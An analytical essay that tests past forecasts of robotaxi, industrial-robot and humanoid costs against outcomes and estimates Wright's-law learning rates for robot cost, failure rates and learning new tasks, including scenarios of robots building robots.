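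In January 2025 Musk said that Tesla's internal plan was to build about 10,000 of its Optimus humanoid robots that year, and that he expected to make several thousand. Tesla does not appear to have come close. Wang (2026), in *Humanoid robot production surges*, puts world production in 2025 at just over 20,000, with about 70% built by the five largest makers, all Chinese. Two of them, Unitree and Agibot, made more than 11,000. That leaves about 3,000 for the other three, so the fifth-largest made at most about 1,000, and Tesla, which was not among the five, made fewer than that. According to ARK Invest, Tesla announced in 2026 that it would convert a California car line to build Optimus.

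### The cost of a robotaxi ride

Keeney forecast that a robotaxi ride would cost passengers 35 cents a mile in 2020, half the cost of running a private car. A later edition, *Autonomous Mobility* (Keeney, 2022), gave a figure of 25 cents "at scale". In 2026 ARK again gave 25 cents, still as a price that Tesla could offer in future.

The revenue forecasts depended on such prices. Keeney expected robotaxis to bring in more than $700 billion a year in the United States by 2030, while Goldman Sachs now forecasts $48 billion for 2035. She based her view of demand partly on San Francisco, where Uber cut its price per mile by 58% in 2014 and its miles rose eightfold. That implies each 1% fall in price brings about 2.4% more travel. But Uber was new and growing quickly anyway, so the price cut probably caused only part of the rise.

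Hardware costs have fallen, though little cost data is public. Keeney put the cost of a car's sensors and computers at about $150,000 in 2012 and expected it to fall to $1,000–$2,000 by the time robotaxis went on sale. Waymo has not published its vehicle cost by generation, so ARK Invest estimated it in 2024 from public statements. The car in ARK's estimate had 29 cameras and five lidars (laser sensors that measure distance). Waymo's next generation has 13 cameras and four lidars, so part of the saving comes from a redesign with fewer sensors.

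Chinese companies have disclosed more about their costs. Baidu announced a cost of 480,000 yuan for its fifth-generation robotaxi in 2021 and 250,000 yuan for its sixth in 2022, a fall of 48%. Pony.ai said that the self-driving equipment in its seventh-generation cars cost 70% less than in the previous generation. These are the companies' own figures for different designs, and a learning rate can't be calculated from them without production totals for each generation.

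A vehicle cost curve also leaves out miles with no passenger. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, and 47.9% of those miles had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% the quarter before, as Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reported. The effect on cost is simple to calculate:

cost per passenger mile = cost per mile driven ÷ share of miles with a passenger

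Waymo drove 1.70 miles for each passenger mile in the second quarter and 1.92 in the third, an increase of 13%. At a learning rate of 20%, that increase cancels the cost saving from about half a doubling of vehicle production. At the third-quarter ratio, Waymo would have to drive each mile for 13 cents to break even at 25 cents a passenger mile. To explain the increase, Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that cars may have been moving into new territory, and that the freeway pause may have left them badly placed. If he is right, the share of empty miles could fall again.

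Remote staff are another cost. In a 2025 comparison of costs per mile, ARK Invest assumed one remote operator for every 10 cars at launch and one for every 100 at scale. If we assume that an operator costs $30 an hour and a car averages 15 miles per hour, remote staff add 20 cents a mile at the first ratio and 2 cents at the second.

Waymo's data suggest that answering requests for remote help costs less than ARK assumed it would at launch. Waymo's California cars stopped for remote help 161,824 times in the quarter, or about once every 200 miles. If each request took five minutes, an average of about six people would have been busy at any moment, at a cost of roughly 1 cent a mile. The true figure is higher because the company must also pay staff to be ready for peaks like the San Francisco blackout. The cars drove 18% more miles in the later of the two quarters but needed help at the same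 rate per mile, though two quarters are too few to show a trend.

### Industrial robots

ARK's forecast for factory robots applies Wright's law properly, with cumulative production as the measure of experience and a stated learning rate. Korus (2017), in *Industrial Robot Cost Declines Should Trigger Tipping Points in Demand*, put the rate at about 50% but did not publish the data behind it. He forecast that the cost of a robot would fall from $31,000 in 2015 (the figure Asian Robotics Review quotes) to less than $11,000 by 2025, and that sales would rise from about 380,000 robots in 2017 to 3.4 million in 2025. The Boston Consulting Group expected a price of about $24,000 because it thought material costs would prevent a further fall. Korus replied that 3D printing could cut material use by up to 75%.

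The average revenue per robot fell from about $31,100 in 2018 to $25,600 in 2024, according to figures from the research firm Interact Analysis in The Robot Report's *Global industrial robot market contracted 5.8% last year, reports Interact Analysis* (2025). Figures from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, suggest hardly any fall. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) valued a year's installations at $16.7 billion. If that value is for 2024, when factories installed 542,076 robots (IFR, 2025), the average was about $30,800. On either measure, BCG's forecast was much closer than ARK's. Factories installed just over 600,000 robots in 2025, according to IFR's *Press Releases* (2026), which is less than a fifth of ARK's forecast.

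By a rough count, cumulative production grew by 0.75 to 1 doublings from 2018 to 2024, so the fall in average revenue implies a learning rate of about 20%. US consumer prices rose by about 25% over the same period, and adjusting for that brings the rate closer to 40%, still below ARK's.

ARK's learning rate and sales forecast were both too high, and they contributed about equally to the error in its price forecast. With actual output and a 50% learning rate, the price would have fallen to about $17,000 by 2024. The forecast of $11,000 also assumed sales that never happened. Korus had derived those sales from the forecast price, using buyers' past response to cheaper robots, so underestimating the price also led to overestimating sales.

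The 50% rate may really have been a time trend, like the one for isopropyl alcohol. Korus reported that robot prices had halved in a decade. If cumulative output roughly doubled in that decade, then "50% per doubling" and "7% a year" both fit the same history. They give different forecasts when the forecaster assumes that output will grow faster. The yearly rate would have given about $15,500 for 2025, which is also too low but closer than the forecast based on doublings.

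He also argued that the earlier price falls reflected lower costs, since robot makers' gross margins had stayed fairly stable. But Interact Analysis attributes part of the recent price decline to competition, with many new brands giving up profit for market share. Even the lower learning rate may therefore overstate how much the makers learned.

### Humanoid prices and shipments

Forecasts for humanoids are newer, and most are not yet due. ARK Invest calculated in 2024 that a humanoid costing $16,000 would pay for itself if it were just over 5% more productive than a person. In 2026 it expected the cost of robots like Optimus to fall to $20,000–$25,000 over time because of Wright's law, Krasnova reported.

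Banks have also forecast costs, mostly by year rather than by cumulative output. In 2024 Goldman Sachs estimated that the cost of making a humanoid had fallen by about 40% in a year, to between $30,000 and $150,000. Its analysts had expected a fall of 15–20%. RethinkX, a think tank that promotes forecasts of rapid disruption, cites this as evidence of an experience curve. In 2025 Bank of America forecast that a humanoid's parts would cost about $35,000 by the end of that year and $13,000–$17,000 in the early 2030s. Morgan Stanley was more cautious and forecast that the cost of a humanoid in rich countries would fall from about $200,000 in 2024 to $50,000 in 2050.

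Unitree's list prices seem to have fallen faster than any of these forecasts predicted, but they are for three different machines. Unitree sold its full-size H1 for about $90,000 in 2023, then listed the smaller G1 at $16,000 in 2024 and the still smaller R1 at $5,900 in 2025. The G1 is about as tall as a nine-year-old child, and its basic version has no hands that can handle objects. A company that needs a robot to lift boxes cannot replace an H1 with an R1.

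An average price can mislead in the same way. RethinkX reports that one leading maker's average price fell from about $85,000 in 2023 to $25,000 in 2025. If a maker sold only a $90,000 model at first, then added a $16,000 model and sold seven of those for every $90,000 one, its average price would drop to about $25,000 without either model getting cheaper.

Such prices can produce a plausible-looking curve. Cumulative world output of humanoids grew roughly elevenfold during 2025, or about three and a half doublings. The drop from the G1's price to the R1's over that growth gives a learning rate of 25%, close to the usual figure for manufactured goods, but the R1 is a smaller robot. In 2019, ARK Invest similarly compared the $25,000 price of Baxter, a commercial two-armed robot from 2012, with the $5,000 at which Berkeley researchers thought they could build a different robot, and took the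 result as a sign that robot costs were falling by 20% a year. A usable curve needs the cost of one model, or of models with the same abilities, at several levels of output. List prices also include whatever profit or subsidy the maker chooses.

Shipments have grown about as fast as optimists expected. Bank of America forecast about 18,000 humanoids for 2025, and Wang counted over 20,000, up from fewer than 2,000 the year before. But only about 10% of them went into real-world use, and the rest went mainly to research, data collection and entertainment. Most working projects were small trials that relied on subsidies, strategic investors or supply-chain partners. Makers have therefore had three or four doublings of experience in building humanoids, but the robots have far less experience of paid work.

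Forecasters agree more about the price of humanoids than about when they will be useful. Interact Analysis expects more than 700,000 humanoids to ship for real-world uses in 2035, with market revenue of about $15 billion. That implies roughly $21,000 each, which is within ARK's price range for Optimus. But Interact Analysis expects large-scale commercial use only after 2032, whereas ARK expects humanoids to be as commercially viable by 2028 as robotaxis are today.

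In a 2026 talk that Interactive Brokers published, an ARK analyst said that humanoids were 200,000 times as complicated as robotaxis, but that Wright's law, applied to AI hardware and software, showed a clear path to building them. Nobody can check the 200,000 figure against data, because complexity has no agreed unit. If it meant that failures had to become 200,000 times rarer, humanoids would need about 18 doublings of experience at a learning rate of 50%, and about 55 at 20%.

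### Which forecasts held

| Forecast | Measure of experience | What happened | Where it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARK, 2017: robotaxis available in 2019 | None; trend over time | Driverless public rides near Phoenix in October 2020 | Timing, and then scale |
| ARK, 2017: 35 cents a mile in 2020 | None stated | 25 cents was still a future price in 2026 | Cost and timing |
| ARK, 2017: industrial robots under $11,000 in 2025 | Robots produced, 50% per doubling | About $25,600 in 2024 | Cost and sales |
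| BCG: industrial robots at about $24,000 in 2025 | Past price trend that levels off | About $25,600 in 2024 | Close |
| Musk, 2019: over a million robotaxis in 2020 | None | About 7,000 from all companies in 2025 | Capability |
| ARK, 2024: Tesla robotaxis by mid-2026 | None stated | Small service from June 2025, at first with monitors | Met in a limited form |
| Musk, 2025: several thousand Optimus robots that year | None | Probably under 1,000 | Production |
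| Bank of America, 2025: 18,000 humanoids that year | None | Over 20,000 | Close |

Only one of these eight forecasts used Wright's law with a stated learning rate. Its estimate of cost, the quantity the law describes, was too low by a factor of 2.3 after eight years, whereas Nagy and colleagues found a typical error of a factor of about 1.5 after ten years across many technologies. Hardware forecasts held best when they were cautious or covered a single year. In solar power and batteries, forecasters mostly expected costs to fall more slowly than they did, so the robot forecasts are not evidence that experience curves are generally too optimistic.

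The failures on capability follow a clearer pattern, because Musk and ARK both expected driving software to be ready years before it was. But the two forecasts are hardly independent, since they concern the same technology in the same few years and ARK used Musk's plans in its own scenarios. Neither forecast came from an experience curve fitted to failure rates, so their failure is only weak evidence about whether such a curve would have done better.

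## What learning rate should one expect for embodied AI?

A forecaster who applies an experience curve to embodied AI needs at least three learning rates: one for the cost of a machine, one for its failure rate on a fixed task, and one for the data it needs to learn a new task. The evidence is best for cost, because economists have decades of records for other products. There is hardly any evidence for the new-task rate.

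### How many doublings halve the cost?

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) asked how fast robot production could grow once robots do all the work of making more robots. The essay is a rough research note for Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI. They wanted an experience curve for robots but had no trustworthy data, so they collected figures for other sectors. Each figure is the number of times, n, that production must double before cost halves, which gives a learning rate of 1 − 2^(−1/n).

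| Sector | Doublings that halve the cost | Learning rate | What doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 | 7–50% | Units produced |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 | 24–50% | Units produced |
| Energy | 2–10 | 7–29% | Units produced |
| Other, mostly electrical | 2–5 | 13–29% | Units produced |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% | Research effort |
| Moore's law | 0.2 | 97% | Research effort |
| Agriculture | 2–10 | 7–29% | Research effort |
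| Industrial robots (ARK's figure) | 1 | 50% | Units produced |

Davidson and Hadshar set Moore's law aside as an outlier and concluded that the number of robots will probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. They assume that robots that are twice as easy to make will multiply twice as fast, so this implies a learning rate of 13% to 50%.

The rows for the whole economy, Moore's law and agriculture do not measure production. They come from the work of Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, who compared two growth rates:

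β = growth rate of research effort ÷ growth rate of productivity

In the 2017 version of their paper, β is 3.4 for the whole economy, so research effort must double 3.4 times for productivity to double once. For computer chips β is 0.2, because productivity grew by 35% a year while research effort grew by about 7%.

Chips look much less exceptional when their cost is plotted against cumulative production. In Lafond and colleagues' data, the cost of a transistor halves with every 1.2 doublings of cumulative output and the cost of DRAM with every 1.5, which are learning rates of 44% and 38%. Both are far below the 97% that the Moore's law row implies.

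Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge the difference in a footnote. They think it is reasonable to assume that robot research will double whenever the number of robots does, since more robots provide more data and more chances to experiment. In chipmaking, however, transistor output grew by about 80% a year and research by only 7%. If robot research doubled half as often as the number of robots, the economy-wide figure would rise from three doublings to six, and the learning rate would drop from 21% to 11%.

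ARK's row is also weak, since its 50% rate proved too high for industrial robots. But the range of one to five doublings does not depend on any of these rows. Of the 51 products that Lafond and colleagues studied, 41 fall inside it, and the median product needs about 1.7 doublings. Their collection leaves out products that never improved, so a cautious forecaster would lean towards the slower end of the range.

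This range covers only the cost of making robots. Davidson and Hadshar assume that AI has already learned to do the work, so their figures do not show how quickly deployment would make a robot reliable.

### Three estimates

| Quantity | Measure of experience | Central learning rate | Plausible range | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of making a robot | Robots made | 20% | 10–30% | Moderate |
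| Failure rate on a fixed task | Robot-hours | 15% | 7–30% | Weak |
| Data needed for a new task | General training data | 10% | 0–27% | Very weak |

These numbers are judgements. Each central figure is a weighted average across reference classes, which are groups of past cases that resemble robots in some relevant way. Readers who prefer other weights can recalculate it.

A weighted average of three product groups suggests a learning rate of about 20% for the cost of embodied AI. Half the weight goes to mass-produced goods such as calculators and solar modules, which have a median rate of 20%. A quarter goes to industrial robots, the most similar product. Their record covers at most one doubling, and their rate is about 20% before adjusting for inflation and nearer 40% after, so the average uses 30%. The last quarter goes to whole power plants, at 8%, because some robots need a custom installation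 at every site.

Suppose a humanoid costs $50,000 to make today. Makers had built roughly 22,000 humanoids by the end of 2025, so the millionth is about 5.5 doublings away. The millionth would cost about $28,000 at a learning rate of 10%, $14,600 at 20% and $7,000 at 30%. The figure could be higher, because parts that other industries already buy in huge numbers will get cheaper more slowly.

Buyers also pay to have the robot installed and programmed. BCG reported in 2015 that this engineering work cost about $46,000 for one spot-welding robot, down from $81,000 ten years earlier. Korus puts the price of an industrial robot in 2015 at $31,000, so a 20% fall in that price would have cut the combined bill by only 8%. Sensors, displays and safety barriers together also typically cost more than the robot. A robot that learns its job from a few demonstrations could save more money than a cheaper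 robot that an engineer has to program.

The expected learning rate for failures is 15%, the average of three kinds of evidence, weighted equally because each has a different flaw. American weapons programmes averaged 21%, but their engineers were looking for faults full time. Experiments on robot training data have a median of 14%, but mostly used robots that still failed often. Waymo's injury crashes fell by about 9% over a single doubling of miles, which could be due to chance or easier streets. The low end of the range, 7%, matches both the GO-1 experiments and weapons programmes that paid little attention to reliability. The high end is about the rate achieved by the best of the weapons programmes measured in hours or miles.

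Steeper curves deserve no weight here. The highest rate in Lafond and colleagues' data, 86%, is for cars. It is based on a measure of performance against distance driven, which is similar to fleet miles, but the total distance grew by less than 3% a year. Such slow growth inflates the rate, as it did for isopropyl alcohol. The rates of about 60% from California's disengagement reports also deserve no weight, because the companies chose what to count.

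**New tasks.** Nie and colleagues' trial of reusable skills has only two points, which is too few for a slope. A rough estimate is possible by combining results from other robot experiments. Suppose that a robot's gap to a perfect score on a new task depends on G, the general data it trained on earlier, and N, the demonstrations of the new task itself:

gap = A · G^(−p) · N^(−α)

For a fixed gap, the demonstrations needed are then proportional to G^(−p/α). In Shi and colleagues' results for GO-1, p is 0.10. If α is 0.22, the median in Sartor and Thompson's survey, each doubling of general data cuts the demonstrations needed by 27%. Lin and colleagues found α between 0.45 and 0.84 when they added new places or objects, which would make the cut 14% at the low end and 8% at the high end. The formula assumes that the effects of the two kinds of data multiply and that the gap has no floor, and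 nobody has tested either assumption.

Evidence from factories suggests a lower learning rate. Chipmakers' experience with one generation of memory chip lowered the cost of the next in only two cases out of seven. If learning carried over at 20% in those two and not at all in the other five, the average would be about 6%. Averaging this figure with 14% gives 10%.

Under that estimate, a task that takes 1,000 demonstrations today would take about 350 after ten doublings of general data. At a 27% learning rate it would take 43, and at zero it would still take 1,000. A customer could give the robot 43 demonstrations in an afternoon, but the company would probably have to send a team to give it 1,000.

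### From a million robot-hours to a billion

A fleet that goes from 1 million robot-hours to 1 billion doubles its experience about ten times. Two hundred thousand robots working 5,000 hours each would log a billion hours in a year.

The right starting point depends on which hours count. Factories installed about 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, which would log 2.7 billion hours a year at 5,000 hours each, but most of them repeat a fixed program, so their hours do nothing to train a general model. For robots that do learn, one published figure is Generalist's 500,000 hours of manipulation data, though these are hours of training data rather than paid work. Waymo's 271 million rider-only miles give a third starting point of roughly 18 million hours, if its cars average 15 miles per hour.

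| Starting experience | Doublings to 1 billion hours | Fall in failures at 7% | At 15% | At 20% | At 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 hours (Generalist's data) | 11 | 2.2-fold | 6-fold | 12-fold | 50-fold |
| 1 million hours | 10 | 2.1-fold | 5-fold | 9-fold | 35-fold |
| 18 million hours (Waymo's cars) | 5.8 | 1.5-fold | 2.6-fold | 3.6-fold | 8-fold |

The learning rate affects the result far more than the choice between the first two starting points. Doubling the head start changes the result by one doubling, whereas raising the learning rate from 7% to 30% changes it by a factor of 17 or more.

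How much this fall in the failure rate matters depends on how reliable the robot already is. A robot that drops one item in 100 would, at the central estimate, drop about one in 500 after a billion hours. Some warehouses might accept that. A customer who needs one in 10,000 would have to wait for about 28 doublings of experience, or more than 300 million times the original hours, which no fleet could plausibly log. Even at a 30% learning rate, a fleet that started with a million hours would need nearly 8 billion. Deployment hours alone are unlikely to get robots to that standard unless the true learning rate is well above the range.

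These calculations also treat every hour as equally useful, so a fleet in 10,000 different buildings could do better than the table shows, and a fleet in ten could do much worse.

### When improvement speeds up

A fleet that grows at a steady rate improves at a steady rate. Nagy and colleagues found a similar pattern in most of the technologies they studied, with output growing and cost falling at steady rates. Progress accelerates only if better robots make the fleet grow faster.

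Davidson and Hadshar describe one way that could happen. Once robots build robots, twice as many robots make twice as many new ones each month, so the number of robots grows exponentially even if the design never changes. If experience also makes each robot cheaper to build, every doubling takes less time than the one before. They guess that the first doubling once production is fully automated might take about a year, compared with six years for the latest doubling of the world's robots.

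| Doublings before the growth rate doubles | Learning rate for cost | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 0% | 100% | 10 years |
| 5 | 13% | 87% | 5.8 years |
| 3 | 21% | 79% | 4.4 years |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 2 years |

In this model, even a low learning rate produces acceleration, but the condition is stricter for software. With a fixed stock of computers, better software is the only source of extra researchers, so progress speeds up only if software improves twofold more than once each time the total research effort behind it doubles. Davidson's median estimate is 1.2 times, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, so he thinks software progress may or may not speed up. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, he and his colleague Will MacAskill argue that the case for self-improvement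 is stronger for physical industry.

The advantage depends on full automation. As long as people do some of the work, or one essential machine or material stays expensive, that input limits how fast production can grow. RethinkX also expects robots that build robots to make costs fall further, but robot labour can save only the labour share of the cost unless robots also mine and refine the materials.

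Learning from deployment is closer to the software case than to the factory case. Making fewer mistakes does not let a robot build more robots, so the fleet grows only if customers respond by using more of them. The deployment loop accelerates (b·e above 1) only if each 1% fall in failures raises usage by more than 4.3% at a learning rate of 15%, or by more than 1.9% at 30%.

### Would more capable AI learn on a steeper curve?

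The learning rates in Davidson and Hadshar's table come from human-run industries. Some readers of their essay objected that a far more capable AI would need fewer experiments and less hands-on practice to find the same improvement, so its experience curve should be steeper.

The reply was that it might only start further along the same curve. If an AI learns k times as much from every unit produced, the experience curve becomes

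C(x) = C₁ · (k · x)^(−b) = k^(−b) · C₁ · x^(−b)

The factor k lowers the whole line without changing its slope. With k at 10 and b at 0.32, cost falls once by 52%, then by 20% per doubling as before. With 10 billion robots, an industry run by such an AI would grow as fast as a human-run industry with 100 billion.

For the slope of the experience curve to change, the AI's learning advantage over people, k, must keep growing. Raising the learning rate from 20% to 30% requires k to grow by about half with every doubling of output. An AI that learned ten times as much as people from each robot at the start would have to learn about 630 times as much after ten doublings. Supporters of the one-time view see no reason for k to grow like that.

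Their critics answered with examples in which ability does make a difference. A modern engineer who knows the physics can build a sound rope bridge at the first attempt, while earlier builders might have needed a thousand failures. Those builders may never learn what the engineer could work out in advance, however many bridges they make. In another thought experiment, ten-year-olds run a robot factory, and they might never make a working robot no matter how much they practised. Both sides could accept that greater ability raises the ceiling, so that people would stop improving at a point where an AI would continue.

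The two views are hard to tell apart in practice, because a company that adopts a better AI every year gets a series of one-time gains that, over five or ten years, looks just like a steeper curve. The search models give some support to the one-time view, since their exponents depend on the product and not on who improves it, although they assume random trials. The one-time view seems the safer default for forecasting failures, because even a brilliant engineer has to learn from real sites which rare events happen. The upper limit of 30% leaves some room for a steeper curve.

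### What would change the estimates

Better models and more compute can reduce failures without any new robot-hours. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the computing power per dollar of AI chips doubles about every two years and that algorithmic efficiency doubles at least once a year, which together make about one and a half doublings a year. If each doubling cut failures by 10% (an assumed figure), failures would fall by about 15% a year even for a company with no fleet. A company with a true learning rate of 15% that also doubled its robot-hours every year would appear to have a learning rate of 27%, so a published curve that steep would not by itself justify an estimate above 15%.

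**Simulation and human video** add experience without deploying robots to customers. Suppose a company with 1 million real robot-hours trains on a billion simulated hours, each worth 1% of a real one. Its effective experience rises from 1 million hours to 11 million, and at a learning rate of 15% its failures fall by 43%. But the next billion hours of real work would amount to 6.5 doublings of experience instead of ten, and would cut failures by a factor of about three instead of five. Good simulation would therefore improve robots but make deployment less important.

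Video of people doing chores works the same way in principle, since it is plentiful and cheap. It shows what a finished job looks like but does not record the forces and joint movements a robot needs, so it may do more to reduce the number of demonstrations needed for a new task than to remove the last failures from an old one. The estimate for new tasks has the weakest evidence, so a single good experiment on human video could change it substantially.

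A fleet's average failure rate also changes when its jobs get harder or easier, so a change in that average alone should barely shift the estimated learning rate. Separate failure rates for each task would be more useful, and a few years of such data from one large fleet would be better evidence than all the reference classes used here.
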